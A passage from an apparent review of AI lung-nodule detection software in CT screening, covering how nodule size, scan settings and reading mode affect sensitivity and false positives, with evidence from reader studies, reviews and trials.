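Small nodules are hard to find because they fill so few voxels. If a voxel measures 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 mm, a ball 4 mm across fills about 68 of them and a ball 10 mm across fills about 1,070. About 58% of the smaller ball's volume lies within half a millimetre of its surface, compared with 27% for the larger one. Voxels at the surface average the densities of nodule and air, so a small nodule also looks fainter.

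Small size also makes false marks more likely, because a short piece of vessel or a lymph node can look just like a small nodule. Software that has to detect faint 4 mm spots will mark more of these by mistake. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Performance of Deep-learning-based Artificial Intelligence on Detection of Pulmonary Nodules*, tested software on 200 scans from a hospital in Tianjin. It made 4.9 false marks per scan, but only 1.5 when they excluded nodules under 5 mm. In HANSE, by contrast, most of the Siemens prototype's false marks were 6 mm or larger. One likely reason is that the HANSE reference standard included extremely small nodules, so more of the small marks counted as correct.

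Software can find more small nodules without finding more cancers. In Tianjin, the software found 99.1% of the 889 non-calcified nodules, while the original radiology reports included 43%. The software found about 500 more nodules, but both it and the radiologists found all 133 cancers. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because the scans came from patients whose cancers doctors had already confirmed. Still, the result fits the NELSON trial's finding that nodules under 100 mm³ carried no added cancer risk at the first screening.

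A correct mark on a solid nodule under 6 mm usually changes nothing for the patient, unless the nodule is new since the last scan. The mark takes the radiologist time to review, and if the software measures the nodule as slightly too large, it can lead to a needless repeat scan. But a record of a small nodule makes later growth easier to recognise.

### Half a millimetre at the action limit

A difference in nodule diameter smaller than the width of a typical voxel can change when a person is next scanned. A nodule 5.5 mm across has a volume of 87 mm³ (V = πd³/6), and one 6.0 mm across has a volume of 113 mm³. Under both Lung-RADS and the European rules, a person with the larger nodule has an early repeat scan, while a person with the smaller one waits for the next routine scan.

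Volume depends on the cube of the diameter, so a small percentage error in diameter becomes a percentage error about three times as large in volume. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, measured volume errors with a phantom, a model of a chest containing artificial nodules of known size. Radiologists' volume measurements on ordinary CT images were off by 15% on average. Commercial software from Infervision and Shukun had larger average errors, and software from Siemens and United Imaging had smaller ones. With a 15% error, a 113 mm³ nodule could measure anywhere from 96 to 130 mm³, so it could fall below the European limit of 100 mm³.

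The scanner's settings affect the measured size too. A scanner computes its images from raw X-ray data, using a filter called the reconstruction kernel. A soft kernel gives smooth images, and a sharp kernel gives crisp edges but more visible noise. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) compared soft and sharp images computed from the same raw scans in the NLST, so the patient, nodule and radiation dose were identical. The diameter that the software reported still changed by an average of 0.27 mm. For a 6.0 mm nodule, a reduction of that size lowers the calculated volume from 113 to about 99 mm³.

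In a larger sample of 367 nodules, changing the reconstruction kernel moved the measured diameter across a 6 or 8 mm threshold for 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm, 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm, and none over 10 mm. Soliman counted a crossing only if the diameter changed by more than 0.41 mm, the variation expected between two scans of the same nodule. The test's main weakness is that it used a single research detector, which estimated size from the box it drew around each nodule. Commercial products that outline the nodule itself may do better or worse.

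These errors can make a nodule seem larger or smaller than it is, but they probably add more false-positive screens than they remove. Small nodules are more common than large ones, so more people have a nodule just below the limit than just above it. If the software mismeasures the same share of both groups, it moves more people into early follow-up than out of it.

### Subsolid nodules

Subsolid nodules stand out less from the surrounding lung than solid ones do. Healthy lung measures roughly −850 HU. In Chen and colleagues' phantom, the solid nodules measured +100 HU, and the purely hazy ones ranged from −800 to −350 HU. The faintest were only about 50 HU denser than lung, a difference that image noise can easily hide.

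Three of the four products still found more of the purely hazy nodules than radiologists reading ordinary CT images did. They were less reliable at assigning a Lung-RADS category, especially for part-solid nodules, which have a solid core inside a hazy area. In another phantom test, reported in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, the software missed small hazy nodules, some of which the radiologists could not see either. It also missed some hazy nodules of 8 mm or more, for unknown reasons.

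Software can detect a subsolid nodule but still get its type wrong. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, ran Aview on four versions of the scans of 300 people in a Chinese screening programme. On the version with the same kernel that the radiologists had used, it correctly classified only one of five part-solid nodules and called three solid. Five is a very small sample, but the error matters because software that treats the whole nodule as solid, instead of judging it by its solid core, can recommend follow-up that is too early or too intensive.

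### Nodules on the pleura, a vessel or a cyst

Like earlier CAD, newer software can still miss nodules on the pleura by classifying them as outside the lung. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, most of the solid nodules that the software missed lay outside the area it had identified as lung. Aview also missed a 90 mm³ nodule on the pleura in all four versions of one Chinese scan.

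A nodule attached to a vessel causes a different problem. Even if the software finds the nodule, the measured volume depends on where it draws the boundary with the vessel. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, Aview found a vessel-attached nodule in all four versions and measured it as the largest nodule in three, but in the fourth it measured another nodule as larger. Since follow-up usually depends on the most suspicious nodule, such a change can matter even when the software has missed nothing. Phantom tests can understate this problem. Chen and colleagues placed their artificial nodules between the vessels, so the 92% to 95% sensitivity of the three best products is weak evidence of how well they handle attached nodules.

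Some lung cancers begin as a thickening in the wall of an air-filled cyst. They may look like a crescent or an uneven ring, whereas detectors are mostly trained on compact, roundish nodules. Detectors may therefore miss these tumours, but there is little direct evidence. The phantom contained none, and Mao and colleagues did not report results for them separately.

### Nodules inside the airways

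Radiologists concentrate on the lung tissue, where nodules are far more common, and often overlook tumours inside the airways. *Artificial intelligence for the detection of airway nodules in chest CT scans* (Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 10 of 15 missed lung cancers were in the bronchi, and an analysis of a large screening trial in which 5 of 22 were. The missed tumours in the first study averaged 1.2 cm across.

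A general nodule detector may not search the airways properly, so two teams trained networks specifically for airway nodules. Hendrix and colleagues' network found 75.1% of 186 airway nodules from a Dutch hospital. It made 0.25 false marks per scan in patients without airway nodules and 0.56 in patients with them. Lowering the threshold until it made one false mark per scan in the first group raised sensitivity only to 77.4%.

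The results by type of tumour were surprising:

| How noticeable the tumour was | Tumours | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 25 | 75% |
| Relatively obvious | 28 | 96% |
| Subtle | 16 | 94% |
| Very subtle | 23 | 52% |

The very subtle tumours that the network missed were in the smaller airways, where it may have mistaken them for mucus. The obvious tumours it missed had often blocked an airway and made the lung behind it collapse, so they no longer looked like nodules. The misses among very subtle tumours are more worrying, because a radiologist would be unlikely to overlook a collapsed part of the lung.

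Liu and colleagues got a similar result on patients from four Chinese hospitals that had not supplied training scans. Their network found 73.7% of the nodules, with 0.77 false marks per scan. Many of the false marks were on folds in the windpipe or on hardened airway walls. In 136 people without airway nodules, the rate was 0.29 per scan. However, their average age was 34, so their airways were probably much cleaner than those of older smokers.

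The software could still be useful, because radiologists miss many airway nodules on their own. On 50 of the scans, four radiologists found an average of 39.5% of the airway nodules without the software's marks and 72.9% with them. In one patient, the software marked a cancer on a scan from November 2021, but radiologists had not identified the cancer until July 2023.

In screening, however, most marks from such a tool would be false. Liu and colleagues cite a Korean study of 53,036 screened people, of whom 0.6% had an airway nodule. At that rate, about six in 1,000 people would have one. Software with the Dutch network's error rates would find the nodule in four or five of those six and make about 250 false marks across the 1,000. Many of the nodules it found would be harmless plugs of mucus.

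### Large masses

Very large tumours can also go unmarked. One man in the Chinese screening programme had a mass of 39,810 mm³ (about 42 mm across if spherical), and Aview did not mark it in any version of the scan. Its developers had set it to ignore anything over 30,000 mm³ (about 39 mm across) to limit false marks. The network was also trained on LUNA16, whose labels cover only nodules up to 3 cm.

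A radiologist is very unlikely to miss a 4 cm mass, so the software's failure to flag one is dangerous only in first-reader mode. That mode would need a separate check for large masses.

### Radiation dose

Lower doses make CT images noisier, but moderate reductions seem to have little effect on detection. Radiology Business' *AI offers faster, easier pulmonary nodule detection* describes a 2019 study that trained and tested a detector on 12,754 thin-slice scans from several Chinese hospitals. The detector found 74% of nodules at one false mark per scan and 86% at eight. Its performance did not differ significantly with radiation dose, patient age or scanner manufacturer, though comparing doses across different patients can easily miss a modest effect.

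Tests that scan the same nodules at several doses are better at detecting an effect of dose. In Chen and colleagues' phantom, the products performed about equally well at a standard dose and at a low dose about a third of that. At an ultra-low dose, less than a tenth of the low dose, the sensitivity of the three fully automatic products fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the specificity of one of them fell by 23 points. Oddly, the fourth product became more sensitive as the dose fell. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* reports stable detection across dose levels in a phantom.

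The one direct comparison of doses in real patients involved children and young people. AuntMinnie's *Caution needed when using LDCT with CAD systems for kids* describes 73 patients aged 4 to 20 who were scanned twice in the same visit, at 1.77 and 0.32 millisieverts. According to Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans*, two detection systems were both less sensitive on the low-dose scans, especially for nodules under 5 mm. The systems had been trained on adults, and the lower dose was about a fifth of the NLST average, so the result does not show that adult screening doses are too low.

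Noise may weaken detection even when it causes few misses. When Soliman added simulated noise to scans, the detector gave nodules lower scores, mostly those under 6 mm, but still found nearly all of them. A product with a high score threshold would be more likely to miss those nodules.

Radiation dose may affect software that judges whether a nodule is malignant more than software that only finds nodules. In *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification Using Radiomics*, Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on standard-dose scans. When tested on low-dose scans, it recognised only 57% of the nodules that radiologists had rated as probably malignant. Training on images altered to resemble low-dose scans raised this to 74%, but the test set contained only about 35 such nodules, so the improvement amounts to roughly six more nodules recognised.

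### Slice thickness

Thick slices have a clearer effect because they average a nodule with the lung above and below it. Suppose a solid nodule 4 mm across has a density of 0 HU and the surrounding lung −850 HU. If the nodule lies in the middle of a 5 mm slice, the density measured through its centre is about −170 HU. If it lies half in one slice and half in the next, the measured density is about −510 HU in each, and the solid nodule looks faint and hazy.

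Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a pilot study from March, tested this with a RetinaNet trained on LUNA16. On 21 scans with 126 reference nodules, the results were:

| Version of the scans | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Noise simulating half the dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| Noise simulating a quarter of the dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| Simulated 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
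| Simulated 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The pilot is consistent with the 2019 study. Both found that dose had little effect, and the 2019 study used only thin slices, so it could not have detected a problem with thick ones.

The pilot's exact figures deserve little weight. It tested one model on a few scans and simulated every change. Adding noise to finished images does not reproduce all the effects of a lower dose, and averaging neighbouring slices only approximates a real thick-slice scan. The test and training scans both came from LIDC-IDRI, although Soliman presents the starting sensitivity of 45.2% as typical of software on unfamiliar scans. The pilot also had six reference nodules per scan, compared with 1.3 in LUNA16 under a similar three-reader rule, so it may have counted tiny nodules that the model had been trained to ignore.

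Soliman's larger follow-up, *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, gives a better estimate. It used 154 scans and counted only nodules on which all four radiologists had agreed. Sensitivity was 84.8% on the original scans, 82.4% with 3 mm slices and 71.6% with 5 mm slices. At 5 mm, sensitivity also depended on where the nodule lay relative to the slices. The detector found about 80% of nodules in an intermediate position, about 62% of those lying almost evenly across two slices, and 66% of those near the centre of a slice. Simple averaging does not explain the low sensitivity near the centre.

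The follow-up also compared slice spacing with nodule diameter. Sensitivity was 92.4% when the spacing was less than half the diameter, but 61.4% when the spacing was at least as large as the diameter. Some of this gap must come from size alone, since the second group contains the smallest nodules.

Real reconstructions show the same loss, along with a compensating benefit. *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system* reports these results for 188 nodules:

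| Slice thickness | Sensitivity | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 79.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 mm | 91.5% | 5.2 |
| 0.25 mm | 86.7% | 4.7 |

Reducing slice thickness from 5 mm to 1 mm added 22 correct marks and 149 false ones, about seven false marks for each extra nodule. Slices thinner than 1 mm did not help further.

Small differences in thickness seem to matter little when slices are already fairly thin. Narayanan, Hardie and Kebede (2018), in *Performance analysis of a computer-aided detection system for lung nodules in CT*, found similar performance at 1.25 and 2.5 mm, and Mao and colleagues found no significant difference between 1 and 2 mm. *Deep Learning-Based Slice Thickness Reduction for Computer-Aided Detection of Lung Nodules* reports that slices of up to 1.5 mm are usually recommended for nodules. A screening programme that follows this recommendation should avoid most of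 the loss of performance from thicker slices.

### Reconstruction kernel and scanner maker

The kernel had the largest effect of any setting, but little of that effect was on detection. Mao and colleagues tested whether Aview could identify scans with a noncalcified solid or part-solid nodule of at least 30 mm³. Two radiologists judged that 111 of the 300 scans had one.

| Kernel, with 1 mm slices | Found the radiologists' main nodule | Scan-level sensitivity | Scan-level specificity |
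|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft | 87.4% | 77.5% | 87.3% |
| Sharp | 82.0% | 31.5% | 91.0% |

With the sharp kernel, the software still found most of the nodules but often labelled them as calcified, and so treated the scans as clear. This mislabelling accounted for 58 of its 76 missed scans. Sharp kernels exaggerate edges, which probably made small nodules look denser. The soft kernel had the opposite effect, and the software classified 16 of 53 matched nodules as purely hazy when they were solid. The radiologists had used the medium-soft kernel to judge nodule type, which gave the software an advantage on that version, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

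The software also wrongly flagged fewer scans with the sharp kernel, 17 compared with 24. A screening programme that monitored only false positives would have considered this an improvement.

The evidence on scanner makers is weaker. Khan and colleagues argue that differences in brightness and contrast between scanners can make harmless structures resemble nodules, but they tested their correction for this only on LUNA16 candidates. Soliman found that switching from a soft to a sharp kernel changed the network's internal calculations in nearly the same way on scanners from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba. This suggests that changing kernels causes a similar problem across makers, but it does not show that their error rates are equal.

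Training data are often unbalanced. Of the 1,997 scans used to develop the system in *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system*, 1,001 came from Toshiba scanners and only 62 from Philips. A hospital also cannot always tell from the information stored with a scan whether its settings match those used in testing. In one set of phantom scans that Soliman examined, images reconstructed by two different methods had the same kernel label, "STANDARD", although a simple pixel analysis could distinguish them almost perfectly.

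## Does the software help as a second reader?

German screening rules require second-reader mode, in which the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's marks. The result depends on the radiologist as well as the software's error rates, because the radiologist may dismiss a correct mark or accept a false one.

### How a mark leads to a repeat scan

Because false marks matter only when the radiologist accepts them, their effect across a programme is roughly

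extra false-positive screens = scans × false marks per scan × share of false marks wrongly accepted

Correct marks on overlooked benign nodules add to this number too.

In a hypothetical screening programme, five of the 1,000 people scanned have lung cancer. The radiologist finds four of the cancers alone, then looks at the software's marks. For simplicity, each mark the radiologist accepts is on a different person, who would otherwise have had a negative screen.

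| What the mark is on | Marks | Share accepted | Extra people sent for scans or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel, scar or other false mark | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Overlooked benign nodule of actionable size | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| The fifth cancer | 1 | 100% | 1 |

With the software, the programme finds one more cancer but has 50 more false-positive screens, which lowers its specificity by 5 percentage points (50 of the 995 people without cancer). A product with half as many false marks would avoid only 10 of those 50. If the radiologist mistook the additional cancer for a scar and dismissed the mark, the programme would still have the 50 extra false-positive screens but would find no more cancers than it did without the software.

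### Accepting false marks, dismissing correct ones

Most evidence on how radiologists treat the marks comes from reader studies, in which they read old scans with and without the software, outside their normal work. *Software with artificial intelligence-derived algorithms for detecting and analysing lung nodules* (Geppert, Auguste and colleagues, 2025), a review for the British health service, covers 27 studies of commercial products, many of them reader studies.

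In one of these studies, by Lo and colleagues, 12 general radiologists read 324 low-dose scans. With marks from the ClearRead software, they found 80% of the malignant nodules, up from 65% without them. They also reported 0.39 false findings per scan, up from 0.22, and their specificity fell from 90% to 84%. Much of the increase in false findings probably came from radiologists accepting the software's false marks, although they may also have become more willing to report doubtful spots they found themselves.

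Lancaster and colleagues had radiologists decide whether the largest solid nodule on each of 283 scans reached 100 mm³, the European limit for an early repeat scan. Aview alone wrongly put 53 nodules above the limit. Three radiologists who used Aview made 22, 25 and 25 such errors, so each must have corrected at least 28 of the software's. Two radiologists who used other measuring software made only 6 and 15, but they wrongly put more nodules below the limit (22 and 35, compared with 4 to 21 for the Aview users). The Aview users seem to have accepted some of the software's overestimates of nodule size, but differences between the radiologists' own habits could also explain some of the gap.

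In *Application of computer-aided diagnosis for Lung-RADS categorization in CT screening*, Park, Park and colleagues (2022) had five radiologists read 200 NLST scans with and without software. According to Geppert and colleagues, the radiologists' agreement with the software's categories rose from 0.45–0.57 to 0.58–0.70 when they used it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the radiologists disagreed with each other almost as often as before (18.3% of comparisons, down from 18.6%). Agreeing more with the software helps only when the software is right, and here the radiologists' sensitivity for cancer rose from 85% to 92% but their specificity fell.

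The opposite mistake is also common. In a study by Kozuka and colleagues, two radiologists with one and five years of experience read 117 scans from patients with suspected lung cancer:

| Type of nodule | Found by software alone | Reported by radiologists alone | Reported by radiologists with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 68% | 19% | 33% |
| Part-solid | 71% | 32% | 58% |
| Purely hazy | 72% | 18% | 40% |

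The software found 68% of the solid nodules, but the radiologists reported only 33% even with its help, so they must have left out more than half of the ones it had correctly marked. Some of this may have been deliberate, since many radiologists don't report tiny nodules. Still, a product's own sensitivity is a poor guide to the sensitivity of the radiologists who use it.

The benefit may also depend on the radiologist's personality. In *Evaluation of the influence of human factors towards a new AI-CADe/x system*, Santos, Santos and colleagues asked 12 radiologists to judge 240 cases with and without a tool that finds nodules and estimates their cancer risk. Five radiologists considered the tool's suggestion even when it challenged their first impression, and their performance improved by an average of 6.3%. The seven who tended to stick to their first impression improved by 3.0%. The result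 is only suggestive because there were so few readers and the confidence interval for the group of five included zero. It is relevant to second-reader mode because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the software's marks.

### The Warwick review

*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, published in 2024 by researchers at the University of Warwick and colleagues, is the most thorough review of assisted reading in screening. It covers 11 studies of six products, with 19,770 people, and rates every study at high risk of bias. Seven studies compared trained readers with and without software:

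| What the readers had to find | Studies | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules of any size | 2 | +16 to +56 | −3 to +4 |
| Actionable nodules | 2 | +5 to +13 | −6 to −3 |
| Nodules of at least 100 mm³ | 1 | +20 | −7 |
| Malignant nodules | 1 | +15 | −6 |
| Lung cancer, from a Lung-RADS category of 3 or 4 | 2 | +3 to +7 | −8 to −6 |

The review combines the second and third rows and reports that sensitivity for actionable nodules rose by 5 to 20 points, while specificity fell by 3 to 7 points. It also combines the last two rows and reports that sensitivity for malignant nodules rose by 3 to 15 points, while specificity fell by 6 to 8 points.

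The changes are consistently in the same direction, but their sizes are doubtful. The 56-point gain comes from a Chinese study of 860 people that compared different readers doing different tasks. The hospital's radiologists, who worked without the software, were writing ordinary reports and had little reason to list every 3 mm nodule. The resident who used the software was working under supervision in a study of nodule detection.

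Several studies also used a much higher proportion of abnormal scans than a screening programme would see. In the Park study, 127 of the 200 scans (64%) were in category 3 or 4, compared with the American College of Radiology's estimate of about 15% in practice. Radiologists who expect a nodule on most scans may accept the software's marks more readily. They may also take more risks when no patient will have to come back because of their answer. The studies overlap too, since four of the 11 used NLST scans.

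Only one of the 11 studies in the review tested the software as a second reader, and the rest of the assisted reading was concurrent. That study, by Hsu and colleagues, took place at one hospital in Taiwan, and only 57 of its scans came from lung cancer screening. The hospital had selected people with no nodules or with nodules of at most 10 mm, and 31 of the 57 had never smoked. Three of the six readers were still in training.

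The order of reading made almost no difference in that study. Sensitivity was 80% in second-reader mode and 79% in concurrent mode, and specificity was 82% and 81%. If that holds elsewhere, the concurrent studies are a fair guide to how well the software works as a second reader. But 57 scans are too few to rule out a meaningful difference, and the readers were looking for nodules of any size rather than deciding whom to call back.

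### The estimate per million people

To illustrate what such changes would mean, the Warwick review applied them to a million people attending screening, of whom 0.5% have lung cancer, as in the NELSON trial. That gives 5,000 people with cancer and 995,000 without:

more cancers found = 5,000 × gain in sensitivity

more people under needless surveillance = 995,000 × loss in specificity

The result is 150 to 750 more cancers found and 59,700 to 79,600 more people who have repeat scans or further tests without having cancer. These ranges are easy to misread, because the smallest benefit and the largest harm come from the same study:

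| Source of the changes | More cancers found | More people under needless surveillance | Needless surveillance per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues (+15 and −6 points) | 750 | 59,700 | 80 |
| Korean screening programme (+3 and −8 points) | 150 | 79,600 | 531 |

A programme might well accept putting 80 people under extra surveillance for each additional cancer found, since most would need only a repeat scan, but 531 people per cancer is much harder to defend.

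The Korean figures need a closer look, because they are the only ones in the estimate that come from radiologists' normal work. The programme screened 1,821 people before it introduced Aview and 4,666 afterwards. Geppert and colleagues give its specificity for three ways of measuring a nodule's diameter:

| Period and measurement | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Before Aview, transverse plane | 90.9% |
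| With Aview, transverse plane | 89.6% |
| With Aview, largest of three perpendicular planes | 86.5% |
| With Aview, longest diameter in any plane | 83.1% |

The 8-point loss appears to come from comparing the first row with the last, which differ in both the software and the measuring rule. Using the longest diameter in any plane puts more nodules over the size limit, because that diameter can't be smaller than the one in the transverse plane (the ordinary horizontal slice).

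With the same rule in both periods, specificity fell by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 93.8% before and 93.5% after. In a million people, that fall in specificity would put about 13,000 more under needless surveillance, with no additional cancers found. The radiologists recorded more nodules after the change, 1.07 per person instead of 0.76, but few of the extra ones seem to have affected the screening result.

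The benefit is no more certain than the harm. The Korean programme had 16 cancers in the first period and 31 in the second, so a three-point gain in sensitivity amounts to about one cancer. The people screened and some of the radiologists also differed between the periods, and about 98% of the people screened were men.

### The meta-analysis of October 2026

Five of the seven studies included in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested software as a second reader. In those five, sensitivity ranged from 21% to over 73% without the software and from 38% to nearly 86% with it.

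All seven were retrospective reader studies, with 805 patients in total. They date from 2010 to 2022 and cover both earlier CAD and deep learning. Some patients were scanned because of symptoms or a known cancer, so not all were screening studies.

Singh and colleagues found that software raised sensitivity for nodules by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 18). This estimate uses only three of their seven studies because the others didn't report enough data. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats each reader's decision about each nodule as independent, even though the same people read the same scans twice. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their findings exploratory.

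Five studies counted the false positives that readers reported per scan. With the software, the number rose by 0.05 to 1.86 in four studies and fell slightly in the fifth. These figures exclude marks that the radiologists dismissed. The increases amount to 50 to 1,860 additional false findings per 1,000 scans, but many of these could be too small to need follow-up, so they don't translate directly into false-positive screens. Singh and colleagues did not calculate an average because four of the five studies gave no measure of spread and the studies defined a false positive differently.

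They also split the gain in sensitivity by nodule size and by the readers' experience:

| Group | Studies | Gain in sensitivity (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules up to about 5 mm | 3 | 16.3 | 7.4 to 25.3 |
| Nodules of about 6 to 10 mm | 3 | 13.5 | 7.3 to 19.7 |
| Less experienced readers | 3 | 17.4 | 3.3 to 31.6 |
| Experienced readers | 1 | 11 | Not calculated |

Little can be concluded from the differences between these groups. The first row includes one study's result for all nodules of at least 3 mm, and the second includes the same study's result for all nodules of at least 5 mm, so many of the same nodules appear in both. The "less experienced" group includes a radiologist with five years of practice, who would have counted as senior in another of the studies.

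The Taiwanese study by Hsu and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison, because trainees and senior radiologists read the same 150 scans, including the 57 from screening. When the software's marks were visible from the start, trainees' sensitivity rose from 52% to 74% and seniors' from 73% to 83%. Trainees with the software therefore found about as many nodules as seniors without it, but their specificity was lower, at 74% compared with 86%. The software compensated more for trainees' missed nodules than for their difficulty in judging what they saw.

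A British study in the Warwick review found a larger gap. Two radiographers with no experience of reporting chest CT used the Veolity software on scans that radiologists had already read in practice. The radiographers had a sensitivity of 71% for actionable nodules and a specificity of 92%, compared with 91% and 97% for the unaided radiologists.

Singh and colleagues think second reading keeps radiologists in practice because they first read each scan alone, a benefit these numbers don't measure. Trainees who always start with the software's marks may never learn to find nodules without them, so they suggest departments alternate between concurrent reading and second or unaided reading, though none of their seven studies tested whether that preserves skill.

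Neither review provides a dependable figure for deep-learning software as a second reader in screening. The Warwick review covers newer software, but almost entirely in concurrent mode. The meta-analysis covers second reading but relies partly on studies of earlier CAD.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids many of the weaknesses of reader studies, because radiologists make real decisions about real patients and scans are randomly assigned to be read with or without software. Hwang, Lee and colleagues carried out such a trial in Seoul between May and September 2025, with 911 people who had chosen to have a low-dose CT scan as part of a health check-up (*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*). According to Yee's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, the software was a version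 of Aview, and the ten thoracic radiologists had between one and 25 years of experience after their specialist training.

| Result | With software (447 people) | Without software (464 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported nodule | 52.9% | 32.6% |
| Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Radiologist recommended a follow-up scan | 15.3% | 7.4% |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 0 | 0 |

Radiologists recommended a follow-up scan for about 68 people in the software group and 34 in the group without it. Since nobody was diagnosed with lung cancer, every positive screen was, as far as anyone knows, a false positive. Specificity was therefore 83.1% with software and 89.7% without. This 6.6-point drop is within the Warwick review's range of 6 to 8 points, so artificial reading conditions can't be the only explanation for that range.

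The trial can't show whether the software finds more cancers. Half the participants had less than about seven months of follow-up, and some of the extra nodules could still prove malignant. Unlike most screening programmes, the trial also didn't require participants to be heavy smokers. In a higher-risk group, more of the extra nodules would probably be cancers. Yee reports that Hwang and colleagues raised the same concern about the resources that extra follow-up would use where lung cancer is uncommon.

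The radiologists in Seoul could see the software's results on their image display, so that study did not test second reading either. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes the closest substitute, a simulation in which radiologists looked at a scan again if the software indicated a finding they had missed. Neither this nor giving them the software's help on every scan lowered the share of people called back.

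A trial in Taipei is designed to follow people for longer. According to its registry entry on Syfrah (2025), researchers plan to randomly assign 1,120 participants to assisted or ordinary reading, then count false positives within six months, and lung cancers and deaths for up to five years. The trial had not started recruiting when the entry was last updated, in December 2025, and is due to end in December 2031. It is too small to detect a difference in deaths. If 0.5% of participants had cancer at the first scan, there would be about six cases across both groups. The NLST needed more than 53,000 people to show that screening itself saved lives.

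### Interval cancers, biopsies, stage and deaths

For someone deciding whether to use the software, patient outcomes matter more than the number of extra nodules it finds. One useful outcome is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a negative scan. If the software catches cancers that radiologists miss, this rate should fall. The studies in the two reviews and the Seoul trial have not shown such a fall.

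Indirect evidence suggests that the software could help as a second reader. *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening* reviewed earlier NLST scans of 113 people later diagnosed with lung cancer. On 74 of those scans, the researchers could see a cancer that the original readers had missed. Deep-learning software marked 70 of the 74.

A mark would have helped only if the radiologist had accepted it and the earlier diagnosis had made a difference. Radiologists often dismiss correct marks. The researchers found no significant difference in stage or death rate between the patients with missed cancers and all patients with screen-detected cancers. That comparison may have been too small to reveal a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that the software would have saved lives.

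The other outcomes are just as uncertain. Geppert and colleagues found no study that reported the stage of cancer at detection. Five studies reported numbers of biopsies or operations to remove nodules, but the review found no direct evidence of an effect on patients' health. A later survey of the European market by Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, *Commercially available AI products for CT-based lung cancer screening*, found 60 published studies on 16 products. Only 7% were prospective, and none reported outcomes for patients or society. Six of the products had no peer-reviewed study.

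### Can size limits and better measurement contain the extra recalls?

Supporters of the software argue that it can find more cancers without many more false alarms. In *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, Yee describes a 2026 study by Schroeder and colleagues in which 16 radiologists read 340 scans. With software, their sensitivity for cancer rose from 59% to 73% and their specificity fell from 92% to 91%.

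However, the study left out the patients who cause most false positives. Of the 207 scans without cancer, 146 were normal and 61 showed benign nodules of at most 4 mm. None showed a benign nodule of 6 to 10 mm, for which a radiologist would rightly order a repeat scan. Radiologists' specificity could hardly fall much on such scans, however many real nodules the software marked.

A more practical argument is that programmes can ignore small nodules. *Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* tested this with earlier CAD on 400 scans from the NELSON trial, each also read by two radiologists. Leaving out nodules under 50 mm³ cut false marks from 3.7 to 1.9 per scan. The study concluded that CAD was valuable if programmes excluded small nodules.

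On the same scans, using the software as a second reader would also have meant more follow-up. After exclusions under the screening protocol, 151 findings still needed further evaluation, and only the software had found 33 of them. One of the 33 led to a diagnosis of lung cancer the following year. Two radiologists had missed it, so detecting it was a real benefit, but the programme would also have had to follow up the other 32 findings. If each of those 32 was in a different person, that is 80 people per 1,000 screened. Today's European limit of 100 mm³ would probably have excluded some of them.

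In Seoul, the increase in positive screens came under Lung-RADS, which already leaves most solid nodules under 6 mm until the next yearly scan. Raising this limit further would reduce repeat scans in both groups, and so probably narrow the gap between them, but it would also delay the diagnosis of some small cancers.

Switching from diameter to volume isn't enough either, because volume measurement helps only if the software outlines the nodule correctly. Lancaster and colleagues used a volume limit of 100 mm³, and specificity was still 7 percentage points lower among the radiologists who used Aview.

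There is better evidence for a consistent measuring rule than for the software. In the Korean programme, specificity was 6.5 percentage points higher when nodules were measured in the transverse plane instead of by their longest diameter in any plane. That difference was five times the change that followed the introduction of the software. The transverse rule probably missed one more of the 31 cancers.

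Programmes would also need to check whether a product measures nodules as larger than radiologists do. Geppert and colleagues describe a Dutch test of another product, Veye Chest, on 80 nodules. The software and the radiologists agreed to the millimetre on 54. The software's diameter was larger for 19 nodules and smaller for four, and it failed to measure three. A different product gave smaller diameters than radiologists for subsolid nodules, so a correction that suits one product could make another's measurements worse.

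An estimate of cancer risk might help with benign nodules that really are above the size limit, where better measurement can't. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that radiologists' specificity rose by 5.5 percentage points in the United States and 6.7 in Japan in reader studies of a tool that also scored cancer risk.

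## Can malignancy scores reduce false-positive screens?

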